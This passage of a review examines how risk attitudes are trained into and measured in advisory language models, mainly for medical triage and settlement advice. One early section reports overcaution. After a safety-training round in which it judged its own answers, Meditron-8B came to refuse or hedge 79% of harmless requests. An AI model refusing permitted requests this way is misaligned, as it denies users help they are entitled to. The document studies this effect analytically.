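In each round, the model answered several thousand prompts and a judge model classified every answer as accepting, cautioning or refusing. An accepted harmless request earned 1 point, and a refused or cautioned one earned nothing. For harmful requests, refusal always earned 1 point and acceptance nothing, while caution earned between 0 and 1 depending on how harmful the request was. The researchers then applied Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which needs only a good or bad mark for each answer, followed by DPO. They kept whichever of the two resulting versions did better on a combined measure:

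$$0.6 \times \text{safety score} + 0.4 \times (1 - \text{wrongful refusal rate})$$

The safety score is the average points per prompt, and the wrongful refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refused or met with caution.

This point system deducts one point for either error, but only about 22% of the prompts were harmless, so a model that refused every request would have a safety score of about 0.78. Meditron-8B, a model with extra training on medical texts, went through one round of training in which it judged its own answers. Its safety score rose from 0.57 to 0.81, barely above the score for refusing everything, and its wrongful refusal rate rose from 17% to 79%.

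Counted per request, the weight of 0.6 penalizes wrongful refusals more than harmful answers, although Nghiem and colleagues describe it as giving slightly more consideration to safety. With $N$ prompts, answering a harmful request lowers the combined measure by $0.6/N$. Refusing a harmless one lowers it by $0.6/N$ through the safety score and by another $0.4/(0.22N)$ through the refusal rate, for a total of about $2.4/N$. One wrongful refusal therefore counts about four times as much as one harmful answer, a harm-to-refusal ratio of roughly 0.25:1. Raising the weight to 0.8 reduces this to about twice as much.

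Yet Meditron became much more likely to refuse, because the combined measure was used only to choose between the KTO and DPO versions. Both had already been trained with the equal-points system on mostly harmful prompts. Based on the published test rates, the original model scores about 0.67 on the combined measure and the DPO version about 0.57. Nghiem and colleagues recommend treating the weight as an application-specific risk tolerance. A developer who does this also has to account for the mix of prompts, because the same weight produces a different ratio of error penalties when most requests are harmless.

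The choice of judge also affected how often the model wrongly refused, even with the same prompts, points and starting weights. When Meditron judged its own answers, its ratings understated how strict it had become. When Llama-3B was the judge instead, wrongful refusals after the first round were only about 25% to 27% by its count, even though it tended to count too many answers as refusals.

### Written character descriptions

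A developer can also describe the desired attitude to risk in words and train the model to behave as though that description were always in its prompt. Dhoot and colleagues did this with a "constitution" of 8 to 13 first-person statements. One begins "I am content with enough", and others state the CARA formula and its default coefficient of 0.01 per dollar.

Their method, on-policy distillation, uses two copies of the same model. The teacher has the constitution in its prompt, and the student does not. The student answers a question in its own words. The teacher does not write an answer but computes how probable each token of the student's answer would have been with the constitution in view. For each token, training uses the difference

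$$\hat{r}_t = \log \pi_{student}(y_t) - \log \pi_{teacher}(y_t)$$

where $y_t$ is the token and $\pi$ is the probability that each copy gives it, based on the question and the answer so far. Suppose the student has just written "keep" in a reply about savings. If "keep" had a probability of 20% for the student and 50% for the teacher, the difference is −0.92, and training makes the word more probable in that position. If the teacher's probability had been lower than the student's, training would make it less probable. Over many answers, the student comes to write as the teacher would, without needing the constitution in its prompt.

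The questions covered 960 open-ended situations in 16 areas, including personal finance, health and insurance, and legal settlements. One question was whether to take a 20% raise at a less secure job. None offered a choice between gambles with stated probabilities, because Dhoot and colleagues reserved that format for testing. Training lasted 500 steps and used 17 to 31 million tokens of the students' own answers.

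The table shows how often each model chose the option that the CARA formula recommends, averaged over three sets of gambles with medium to very large stakes. Each model's figure comes from the constitution that worked best for it out of twelve, so the students' results are somewhat better than a developer with a single attempt should expect.

| Model | Before training | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
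| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 54% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 39% | 86% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 86% | 87% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% | 91% | 88% |

All four models followed the constitution when it was in the prompt, but only the two Gemma models kept most of that behaviour without it. Model size does not explain the difference, because the smaller Gemma did much better than the larger Qwen. The larger Qwen student also ended training with a lower loss than the larger Gemma student, meaning its answers were closer to its teacher's token by token, yet it chose the recommended gamble far less often. Qwen may have started closer to its teacher, but the result also fits the concern that most tokens in a long answer have little to do with the decision.

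The amount of training mattered more than most details of the constitution. The Gemma models hardly changed over about the first two million tokens, then improved sharply. A developer who stopped at one million would have concluded that the method did not work on Gemma. The Qwen models improved early and then levelled off.

Dhoot and colleagues varied the constitution in three ways: the number of worked examples, whether it listed values of the utility curve, and whether its statements described an identity ("I am risk-averse") or a procedure for making decisions. Identity statements worked better than procedures on all four models. On Gemma-4-31B, the model made the recommended choice 80% of the time on average with identity statements and 57% with procedures. Worked examples usually made the results worse. On the same model, the average was 77% with no examples, 61% with two and 68% with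 four. Listing values of the curve helped only some models.

The constitution's content caused the change, not distillation itself. A constitution about an enthusiastic curator of a small-town mineral collection left Gemma-4-31B at 19%, close to its starting point, while a risk-seeking constitution lowered it to 3%. The same procedure can therefore push a model in either direction.

The risk attitude these models learned applies to their own money and computing power, not a client's. Under one statement in the constitution, the model's caution does not extend to other people's resources, and the model should follow the preferences of a user who wants the highest expected value. A legal model trained on this text would be taught not to apply its caution to a client who wants to maximise the expected payout from a lawsuit. To give the model a fixed posture towards clients' claims, a developer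 would have to replace that statement with one about how to weigh a client's possible losses. Dhoot and colleagues did not test such a constitution.

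## How consistent a trained-in posture is

The advice a patient gets often depends on which doctor is on duty. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), Chandak, Alkin and colleagues gave 25 US physicians 50 ethically difficult cases, each with two medically reasonable recommendations. One case asked whether to keep a very premature baby on a ventilator. In 24 of the cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same recommendation. The median case split them about 18 to 7. At that split, two identical patients who saw different physicians on the panel would get opposite advice 42% of the time.

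Differences like these are the best argument for a fixed posture. If a developer trains one into an advisory model, similar patients should get similar advice, whoever they are and whenever they ask. Neither a patient who dreads hospitals nor a client who is determined to sue should be able to argue the model out of its caution. A hospital or regulator can also test one behaviour before release instead of a different one for every prompt.

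Whether a model delivers this depends on what "consistent" means. The word covers four properties, and a model can have one without the others.

| Kind of consistency | Test with the man with the tight chest | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer on repetition | Ask the identical question ten times | Some answers send him and others keep him |
| Same answer when irrelevant details change | Reword his message but keep the symptoms | He goes if he sounds worried and stays if he sounds calm |
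| Choices that one threshold explains | Ask about many patients with different risks | The model sends a patient at 12% and keeps one at 20% |
| Same posture in every deployment | Ask about other clinics and other kinds of decision | The model is cautious in triage and bold elsewhere |

Nearly all the measurements below come from general-purpose models. The exception is Wang and colleagues' experiment with models trained to choose between gambles.

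### Repetition

Chandak and colleagues put the same 50 cases to 12 general-purpose models, ten times each, at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks among its probable answers, and at zero the model almost always picks the most probable one. Eleven of the 12 models gave the same recommendation all ten times in at least half of the cases. They were no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians. When the researchers removed the instruction to choose between the two options, the models still recommended one of them about 99% of the time.

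The contrast with the physicians arises partly because one model asked ten times is being compared with 25 people asked once. A physician who saw the same case again might also repeat the advice. The 12 models differed from one another in their priorities about as much as the physicians did. Much of the consistency therefore comes from using a single adviser, and a clinic could get some of it by sending every patient to the same doctor.

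Models are less consistent when they write open-ended advice than when they choose between two options. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing problems, then repeated the questions about ten days later. Physicians judged that the two answers would lead a patient to do the same thing in 94% of pairs from ChatGPT-5.5, 89% from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 85% from Grok 4.1. Some of the differences between paired answers may be due to changes the companies made to their products between rounds.

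ChatGPT-5.5 was the most consistent of the three chatbots and also the safest. It recommended too little urgency on 8% of the high-risk questions, compared with 16% for Gemini and 22% for Grok. Three models are too few to establish a link between consistency and safety, and there is a clear counterexample.

*Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model, on Japanese descriptions of symptoms, asking it to choose one of ten actions, from resting to calling an ambulance. In urgent cases with a narrative prompt, the most common action made up 44% of the answers on average at a temperature of 1, and 91% at a temperature of zero. But every answer at both settings was less urgent than it should have been, so Harada described the effect of lowering the temperature as making the model "more stably wrong". For a sudden severe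 headache that worsened with movement, the most common recommendation at a temperature of zero was self-care.

Some of this gain in agreement comes from the arithmetic of sampling. If a model gives "go" a probability of 70%, two sampled answers match 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$). At a temperature of zero they almost always match, although the weights are the same. To test whether fine-tuning made a posture firmer, testers should compare the models before and after training at the same temperature, preferably above zero.

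GPT-4o-mini's posture was steady at both temperatures. At the higher one, it varied which inadequate action it recommended but hardly ever recommended an adequate one. Harada's prompts may have contributed to this, because they instructed the model to behave as a layperson rather than a clinician. The audit may partly have measured the model's predictions of what patients would do rather than the advice it would give them.

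### Irrelevant details

A detail is irrelevant to a decision if it changes neither the probability of each outcome nor how bad each outcome would be. Judging which details are irrelevant takes expertise. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a benchmark of triage advice, includes versions of patients' messages with a more colourful tone and versions with the patient's gender removed. The tone should make no difference to the advice, but gender changes the probability of some diseases.

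Chandak and colleagues reworded the ethically important phrases in their cases and gave the new versions to three models. Even when they changed every word of a phrase, fewer than 9% of answers differed from the model's usual recommendation, compared with 3% when they repeated the original text. When they reversed the meaning of the phrases, for example by making a patient prefer the other treatment, 23% of answers changed. The reversal test is necessary because a model that ignored the patient entirely would pass the rewording test.

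Rewording a probability can change a model's advice. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven general-purpose models on 240 scenarios about health, finance, careers and consumer rights. Each probability was given either as a chance of success or as the matching chance of failure, so a 60% chance of a good outcome became a 40% chance of not getting it. The models could answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain". The answer changed in 32% of the comparisons, but only 0.6% of them switched between "yes" and "no". The most common change was from "uncertain" to "no" when the prompt gave the chance of failure.

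These results are compatible with the steadiness Chandak and colleagues found. Their models chose between two recommendations, so a shift from "uncertain" to "no" could easily leave the recommendation unchanged. Such a shift would matter to a law firm whose model passes uncertain cases to a lawyer, because the phrasing of a client's question would then help decide whether a lawyer sees it. Zhang and colleagues cut the changes from 34% to 7% by putting the probabilities into one standard form, so a developer may be able to remove much of this inconsistency without retraining the model.

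Rewording barely affects some recent models when the question is a gamble with stated odds. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave models a choice between a sure sum and a 50% chance of 20 tokens (units of play money), and worded the question in 68 ways. With the most extreme fifth of the results left out, the certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash hardly moved. Claude Opus 5's moved by about 0.9 tokens, and by 1.5 depending on whether the sure sums appeared together or one at a time. The researchers call Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but their figures measure spread, and Opus 5's is the largest, so it is the least stable. They think newer models are steadier because those models calculate the expected value more often. That would help less with the man with the tight chest, whose message contains no probabilities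 or costs to calculate with.

A fixed posture also should not change with the user's own appetite for risk, but the posture of general-purpose models does. On the questionnaire that Wang and colleagues used to test their prompts, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions, scored 25.6 ("average") with a neutral prompt and 42.2 ("high") with one that encouraged risk-taking. The base version, without that training, moved only from 27.8 to 31.2. A developer who builds caution into an instruction-following model should test whether a determined user can undo it.

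### Choices that one threshold explains

A model can answer the same question the same way every time without following any rule across different questions. To detect this, a tester has to fit a threshold or a utility function to many of the model's choices and check how many of them the fit predicts.

Training can make a model's choices between gambles much more consistent. When Wang and colleagues fitted utility functions to such choices, the best function predicted 69.6% of the base Llama-3.1-8B's choices and 93.9% of the instruction-tuned version's. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 74.9% and 82.7%. Neither developer was training for a risk posture, so the added consistency seems to have been a by-product. However, base models may have trouble with multiple-choice questions, which would lower their scores for reasons unrelated to risk.

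Further training does not always help. A model built on Llama-3.1-8B and trained on the answers of a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering) fitted worse than the base version, at 60.1%. That is so close to chance that labeling the model "risk-averse" or "risk-seeking" would do little to help predict what it will do next. Cost ratios inferred from a medical model's decisions need the same check of fit.

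The same researchers also tested the models they had fine-tuned for a posture with DPO on choices among four gambles instead of two. Most matched their target functions less often, and the results ranged from 71% to 94%. The Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model trained towards a risk-seeking function fell from 98% to 83%. Randomness in the labels can't explain this drop, because the target function itself still predicted more than 99% of the labels. Choosing among four options is harder, but patients also have several options, including a pharmacist, a clinic appointment and a telephone line, so a posture learned from two-way choices may be less exact when a model advises them.

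*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) measured how often six general-purpose models made the same decision when they rated the danger similarly. The models flew a simulated drone through wind, triaged simulated patients and invested in a simulated market. Each model rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers sorted its decisions into five categories from most cautious to most aggressive. In triage, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 always made the same decision at similar ratings, while Grok 4 did so 66% of the time.

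High agreement here means that a model's decisions are consistent with its own ratings, whether or not the ratings are right. In the drone task, the models rated the danger only after the flight, so the ratings may partly reflect how they had flown.

### The same posture in every deployment

Sun and colleagues also ranked the six models from most cautious to most aggressive in each task. Five of them kept the same order in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the most aggressive model in the drone task but the most cautious in triage and investing. With Grok 4 included, the drone ranking correlates only weakly with the other two (0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement), which could easily be chance with six models.

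A model's posture can change between tasks even if the ranking of models stays perfectly stable. Suppose model A uses a cost ratio of 10:1 in triage and 3:1 in investing, while model B uses 5:1 and 2:1. Model A is more cautious in both tasks, but its threshold for acting rises from 9% to 25%. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that absolute thresholds vary between tasks. A buyer who has tested two models on triage may therefore be able to guess which will be more careful with money, but not the probability at which either will act.

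Mikaelson and colleagues point out that having the same risk posture everywhere may be undesirable if different settings call for different attitudes to risk. They also note that a model that adapts to its setting is harder to predict from a test. They found GPT-5.6 Sol surprisingly insensitive to details such as legal constraints, because it treated each scenario as a set of numbers. Such a model is easy to predict, but it could give an island clinic the same advice as a town clinic when the two need different advice.

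A deployed model's advice can also change when the developer releases a new version. Chandak and colleagues repeated their audit in July 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol, six months after testing GPT-5.2. The newer model was steadier, giving at least nine identical answers out of ten in 92% of cases, compared with 80% for the older one. But its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in 6 of the 50 cases. A hospital that had approved GPT-5.2's advice would have had to test again, and the same applies when a developer moves a fine-tuned posture to a newer base model.

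### The same error for every user

The main objection to a uniform posture is that it also makes errors uniform. Suppose 30% of doctors would give the wrong advice in a certain kind of case. If a thousand such patients each see a different doctor, about 300 get the wrong advice. Suppose instead that a developer trains a model on one doctor's labels, as Savage and colleagues did, and the model reproduces them perfectly. If the developer picks the doctor at random, the average number of patients who get the wrong advice is still 300, but there is a 30% chance that all thousand get the wrong advice.

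Chandak and colleagues call this risk a "deployment monoculture". In their audit, four of the 12 models gave patients' autonomy between 6% and 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. A patient who feels overruled by a doctor can ask for a second opinion, but one who asks the same model again will probably get the same answer and may mistake it for confirmation.

Defenders of a fixed posture can reply that a known, uniform error is easier to correct than scattered ones. If a model always gives the wrong advice to a certain kind of patient, a single test case reveals it. If it does so at random 10% of the time, ten test cases have a 35% chance of missing the problem. A uniform error is also simpler to repair, because a developer who discovers that a model refers patients only above a 40% threshold can retrain it towards 9%. With random errors around the right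 threshold, the developer has nothing comparable to adjust.

This reply depends on somebody finding the error. In Harada's audit, the model that failed nearly every urgent case made no serious triage errors in the mild and intermediate ones, so it would have passed a test without emergencies. The reply also depends on people agreeing on the right advice. They do for a sudden severe headache, but not for many of the cases that divided the 25 physicians. In those cases, a new posture would suit some patients better and others worse.

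Chandak and colleagues suggest consulting several models as one possible response, and this would bring back some of the disagreement. It is unclear how much variety it would add. The six models in Sun and colleagues' experiment covered a narrower range of risk attitudes than 100 people did on the same tasks, though any six people would probably also cover a narrower range than 100. Someone would also have to choose the models and decide how to count their votes, and Chandak and colleagues note that those choices are value judgements too.

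## Measuring the threshold a model has learned

If a model refers patients only when it estimates their risk of an emergency at above 40%, a developer who wants to retrain it has to measure that threshold first. Counting missed emergencies isn't enough, because a model can miss one either because its threshold is too high or because it underestimates the risk. To tell these apart, a tester has to ask the model, for every case, both how likely an emergency is and what the patient should do.

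### The procedure

Economists have long inferred people's preferences from their choices, and Yamin and colleagues apply the same idea in their triage study. The steps are as follows:

1. Choose cases across the whole range of risk, with plenty of them near the suspected threshold.
2. Describe each case to the model and ask only how likely an emergency is. The answer is the elicited probability.
3. Describe the same case in a new conversation and ask only for the decision.
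4. Fit a logistic curve, which gives the chance of a "go" answer at each elicited probability.
5. Find the probability $t$ at which "go" and "stay" are equally likely. This break-even probability is the implicit threshold, and the cost ratio is $(1-t)/t$ to 1.
6. Draw new sets of cases at random from the original set, refit the curve each time, and note how much the threshold varies.
7. Count how many of the model's decisions the threshold reproduces.

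One patient in the triage study is a 58-year-old former smoker whose urine was red once that morning, without pain. The first prompt asks for the probability that he needs emergency care now and mentions no costs or actions. The second asks whether he should go to the emergency department, yes or no.

The tester asks the two questions in separate conversations because stating a belief can change what people do next. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, point out that a tester can avoid this effect with a language model because each conversation starts afresh. When Yamin and colleagues added a model's own estimate to the decision prompt in their study of revealed preferences, the models became more decisive and their implied cost ratios changed substantially. Even with separate conversations, the procedure assumes that the model bases its decision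 on the probability it reports, and fine-tuning may weaken that link.

Here are ten invented patients and the decisions of two models that give them the same probabilities:

| Elicited probability | 2% | 6% | 10% | 14% | 18% | 22% | 26% | 30% | 34% | 38% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady model | Stay | Stay | Stay | Stay | Stay | Go | Go | Go | Go | Go |
| Unsteady model | Stay | Stay | Stay | Stay | Go | Stay | Go | Go | Go | Go |

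Any threshold between 18% and 22% fits all ten of the steady model's decisions. Taking the midpoint, the model behaves as though it sends patients at 20% or above, which implies a cost ratio of 0.80/0.20, or 4:1.

No threshold explains everything the unsteady model does, which is why the procedure uses a curve. The curve assumes that the model is more likely to choose "go" the more costly it would be to stay:

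$$\log\frac{P(\text{go})}{P(\text{stay})} = p \times C_{FN} - (1-p) \times C_{FP}$$

The right-hand side is zero when the two expected costs are equal, so the break-even point is the decision threshold from the original formula. For the unsteady model, the best fit is $-6.5 + 32.5p$, so $C_{FP}$ is 6.5 and $C_{FN}$ is 26, which again gives a 4:1 ratio and a 20% threshold. Under this fit, the patient at 18% has a 34% chance of being sent and the patient at 22% has a 66% chance.

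Only the ratio of 6.5 to 26 reflects the model's priorities. Doubling both numbers would make the curve steeper without moving the threshold, so their size measures how sharply the model switches.

In step 6, called bootstrapping, the tester draws ten cases from the table at random for the steady model, allowing repeats, and finds the midpoint again. About a third of these draws leave out the patient at 18%, which lowers the midpoint unless the patient at 22% is missing too. Over many draws, the middle 95% of thresholds range from 16% to 24%, which corresponds to cost ratios between about 5:1 and 3:1. Ten cases are enough to rule out a ratio of 10:1 but not to distinguish 4:1 from 5:1.

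The last step separates the two models, because the 20% threshold reproduces all ten of the steady model's decisions and eight of the unsteady model's. These scores need a baseline. If a model sends 90% of patients, a rule that sends everyone reproduces 90% of its decisions, but that match is not evidence of the model's threshold. In the ten-patient example, the same rule would reproduce only five decisions.

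Random errors in the elicited probabilities have little effect on the results. In the revealed-preference study, Yamin and colleagues added noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average, and the median cost ratios changed by at most 2.5%. Consistent errors matter more because, as with ADNEX, poor calibration can make a model's threshold look lower or higher than the true risk at which it acts.

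### The ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health tool, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), a team mostly based at Mount Sinai in New York, began the tests reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They made 16 variants of each of the 60 versions by changing the patient's race and sex, adding a barrier to care such as lack of transport, or adding a remark such as a friend's opinion that it was nothing serious, which gave 960 responses.

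Three physicians assigned the right level of care to each vignette: home, a doctor within weeks, a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or the emergency department. For half of the vignettes, which the researchers call edge cases, the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

In 31 of its 64 responses to clear emergencies (48%), the tool sent the patient to the emergency department. In the other 33, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It over-triaged 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home, though it sent none of them to the emergency department. In edge cases where both the emergency department and a doctor's appointment within two days were acceptable, it chose the appointment 73% of the time.

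The 64 responses come from only four vignettes about two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a buildup of acid in the blood). The tool caught 27 of the 32 ketoacidosis cases but only 4 of the 32 asthma cases. It also caught all 128 supplementary cases of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, which brings the share of emergencies it caught to 83%. The 48% figure therefore mostly reflects its performance on asthma.

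In one asthma case, the tool described the patient's slightly high carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor ventilation, but then wrote that the findings did not prove immediate respiratory failure. A doctor who waited for proof would be using a very high threshold. But a model's explanation may not reflect what produced its advice, so this is only weak evidence that the model learned such a threshold.

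### A threshold problem or a recognition problem

Yamin and colleagues reanalysed these vignettes to test whether the tool had failed to detect emergencies or had detected the risk but set its threshold too high. For their main comparison, they excluded 384 edge cases in which the emergency department was one of two acceptable answers, leaving 576 cases, of which 64 were emergencies. The tool caught 48% of these emergencies, with a false alarm rate of about 10%.

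The researchers couldn't get probabilities from ChatGPT Health, so they got them from GPT-5-mini, the model on which the tool reportedly ran, and from other models, including GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5. For each model, they plotted a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the share of emergencies caught against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen emergency gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a model that ranks every emergency above every non-emergency.

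The AUROCs were between 0.95 and 0.99, so all these models, including GPT-5-mini, ranked patients by risk well. Their default decisions differed more than their rankings. Without instructions on how to weigh missed emergencies against unnecessary referrals, the other models caught 94% to 100% of emergencies, with false alarm rates of 12% to 28%. When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share it caught rose by roughly 50% with no increase in unnecessary referrals. They conclude that much of the under-triage came from an unstated preference against referring patients, because this instruction could not have made up for a lack of medical knowledge.

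Two caveats limit this conclusion. The first is that the tool's results fall below GPT-5-mini's curve, meaning that at a 10% false alarm rate it caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's own probabilities would have allowed. A rough calculation suggests the gap is large. If the probabilities of emergencies and non-emergencies follow bell curves of equal width on a suitable scale, an AUROC of 0.95 means catching about 85% of emergencies at a 10% false alarm rate. A tool that caught only 48% purely because its threshold was too high would have a false alarm rate of about 1% rather than 10%. ChatGPT Health therefore seems to have been too strict with some patients and too lenient with others, which no single threshold would produce. Yamin and colleagues suggest it may not have followed one consistent trade-off. They also report the gap is much smaller on a larger set of cases.

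Second, nobody outside OpenAI can reproduce the tool. The version that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested is no longer available, and OpenAI has not published its instructions or safeguards. Yamin and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's decisions matched the tool's published decisions more closely than any other model's did, which supports the comparison. But the tool may have added instructions that changed how the model turned its estimates into advice.

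There is therefore stronger evidence that the model failed in turning risk into advice than that its threshold was too high. Both problems can be fixed without teaching the model more medicine, but lowering the threshold fixes only the second.

### Default thresholds of 18 configurations

Yamin and colleagues measured the models' own defaults by running the full procedure on six general-purpose models: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Fable 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They tested each at three reasoning settings, making 18 configurations.

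This part of the study used 1,248 cases, the original 960 plus 288 supplementary ones. The researchers could include the edge cases because the procedure compares a model's decisions with its own probabilities, which doesn't require knowing which patients really had emergencies. A case that divides physicians is therefore as useful as any other, and often more so because it is likely to be near the threshold.

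All the default ratios favoured avoiding missed emergencies, with what Yamin and colleagues call moderate to strong safety weighting. The ratio varied between models and between reasoning settings of the same model, so a hospital that turned down the reasoning setting to save money could unintentionally change how its model weighs missed emergencies against unnecessary referrals.

The range includes GPT-5-mini, which makes the ChatGPT Health result harder to interpret. By its own estimates, the model leaned towards safety, yet the tool built on it missed half of the clear emergencies in the main comparison. The product's instructions may have raised the model's threshold, or GPT-5-mini may have underestimated the risk, so that patients who needed care fell below even a low threshold. The second explanation is plausible because Yamin and colleagues found that most of the models' probabilities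 were poorly calibrated.

A single threshold reproduced most decisions, generally between 80% and 100%, depending on the configuration and the cost instructions. The fit was worse in the revealed-preference study, which covered heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying, and allowed models to defer. Its fitted costs reproduced between 61% and 82% of the four models' default decisions. Some models deferred almost every time on some tasks, so their decisions on those tasks give little evidence of where their thresholds are.

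The intervals around the ratios may be too narrow. Each vignette appears in 16 variants, so the 1,248 cases come from only 78 vignettes, and a model that misjudges one variant will probably misjudge the other 15. Ramaswamy and colleagues allowed for this by redrawing whole vignettes in their bootstrap. Yamin and colleagues describe redrawing cases, which would overstate the amount of independent evidence if each variant counts as a case.

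### Accuracy and the mix of cases

A single accuracy score can't replace this procedure, because the score depends on how many of the test cases are emergencies. Emergencies made up 11% of the 576 cases in the main comparison. The table compares ChatGPT Health with two rules that ignore the patient's symptoms. In the last column, each missed emergency counts as ten unnecessary referrals.

| Policy | Emergencies caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost at 10:1 |
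|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send nobody | 0 of 64 | 0 of 512 | 89% | 640 |
| ChatGPT Health | 31 of 64 | about 51 of 512 | 85% | about 380 |
| Send everyone | 64 of 64 | 512 of 512 | 11% | 512 |

Sending nobody is the most accurate policy, but it misses every emergency, and it is the worst policy if a missed emergency is considered ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral (10:1). ChatGPT Health does better than both sending nobody and sending everybody only when that ratio is between about 1.7:1 and 14:1. At 20:1, sending all 576 patients would have been better than following the tool.

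The same rules score very differently when emergencies are more common. Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, tested six chatbots on 50 vignettes, 25 of which called for immediate emergency care. They note that always sending the patient to emergency care would be 50% accurate and miss no emergencies. On the ChatGPT Health vignettes, that rule was 11% accurate.

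Two models with equal accuracy, or equal F1 scores, can make different errors. In the urology study, the chatbots chose between the emergency department, a routine appointment and home. Kimi 3.0 and Ant Afu both had an accuracy of 88.67%, but Kimi's advice was not urgent enough in 9 of its 150 responses and too urgent in 8, while Ant Afu's was not urgent enough in 4 and too urgent in 13.

A very good score does not identify a model's threshold either. DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.8-MAX made no errors in deciding which of the 50 patients needed the emergency department. This is reassuring for patients like these, but it suggests few cases were close to either model's threshold. If every emergency had a probability above 60% and every other case was below 5%, thresholds of 6% and 59% would both give a perfect score, even though they correspond to cost ratios of about 16:1 and 0.7:1.

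Comparing studies is even harder because researchers count errors differently. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, reports under-triage rates from 2% to 17% and over-triage rates from 8% to 29%. The 2% rate includes only under-triage that could cause harm, which may explain part of the difference.

### Pairwise comparison

A tester can also measure a trade-off without asking for probabilities, by showing the model two outcomes and asking which is better. *What do LLMs value?* (Chandak, Healey and colleagues, 2026) did this with glucose control in type 1 diabetes. Both low and high blood glucose harm patients, and treatment that reduces one can increase the other.

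The researchers created synthetic patient profiles that summarised readings from a continuous glucose monitor. They had five commercial models compare the profiles in pairs and used the answers to give each profile a percentile rank. They then compared the rankings with two existing measures, time in range and the Glycemia Risk Index. Time in range is the share of time that glucose stays within the target limits. The Glycemia Risk Index also reflects clinicians' views on how serious different levels of low and high glucose are.

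Newer models agreed with the index more closely than older ones. But when the researchers changed individual parts of the profiles, some models weighed mild low glucose against mild high glucose differently from the index. The overall correlation had hidden this disagreement. A model can rank most profiles correctly simply because one patient is worse off than another in every respect.

Changing one part at a time also lets the tester measure the trade-off. Suppose one patient has mildly low glucose for 4% of the day and mildly high glucose for 20%. A second has low glucose for 2%, and the tester gradually increases this patient's time with high glucose. If the model stops preferring the second patient's profile at 30%, two percentage points of low glucose count as much as ten of high glucose, a ratio of 5:1.

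This method avoids errors in the probability estimates, so it is a useful check on the logistic fit, but it measures how a model judges outcomes that are already known. A model might rate a missed emergency ten times as bad as a wasted trip when it compares the two directly, and still tell the man with the tight chest to stay home. If the two methods disagree, the logistic fit is the better guide to what the model will advise.

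### Measuring a model before and after fine-tuning

The models in these triage studies are all general-purpose models or consumer products. To measure how fine-tuning changed a medical model's risk posture, a developer would have to run the procedure on both the original model and the fine-tuned one, with the same cases, prompts and temperature. The training data should not contain the test vignettes or any variants of them.

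Suppose the developer trains a model on the town doctor's labels, and its threshold falls from 25% (a ratio of 3:1) to 10% (a ratio of 9:1). To calculate an interval for the change, the developer repeatedly redraws the vignettes, estimates both models' thresholds from the same redrawn set, and compares the two ratios. An unusual selection of patients will often push both thresholds in the same direction, so using the same set for both models cancels much of that effect.

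The developer should also train a second copy on the same patients with the island doctor's labels. If both copies end up with a threshold of 10%, the labels did not cause the change, which may have come from the style of the answers or some other effect of further training. If the first copy ends at 10% and the second stays near 25%, the labels are the likely cause. The test needs many patients between those two thresholds, where the two doctors disagree.

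The same report should include the share of decisions that the threshold reproduces. If that share falls from 90% to 70% while the threshold drops from 25% to 10%, the model has become more willing to refer patients and also less predictable. The developer should also keep both sets of elicited probabilities, because a change in the estimates can change the advice.

Some of the test questions can state the possible losses, so that the right threshold can be calculated. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) includes an example in which a model can pay a fixed 50 or risk losing 300 if some event occurs. Paying is better when the event's probability exceeds 50/300, or about 17%. If the original model starts paying at 17% on such questions and the trained model starts at 5%, training has made it more cautious even when the losses are stated. If both start at 17%, the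 new posture applies only when the losses are unstated.

### Settlement and filing advice

The procedure works for legal advice if the tester replaces the chance of an emergency with the chance of winning. *AI and the law* (2024) gives a simple model of settlement. A claimant with a probability $P$ of winning an award $J$, who would pay costs $C$ at trial, should accept an offer $S$ when

$$S \geq P \times J - C$$

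Trial is therefore the better choice when $P$ exceeds $(S+C)/J$. For a $100,000 claim with a $35,000 offer and $20,000 in trial costs, the break-even probability is 55%.

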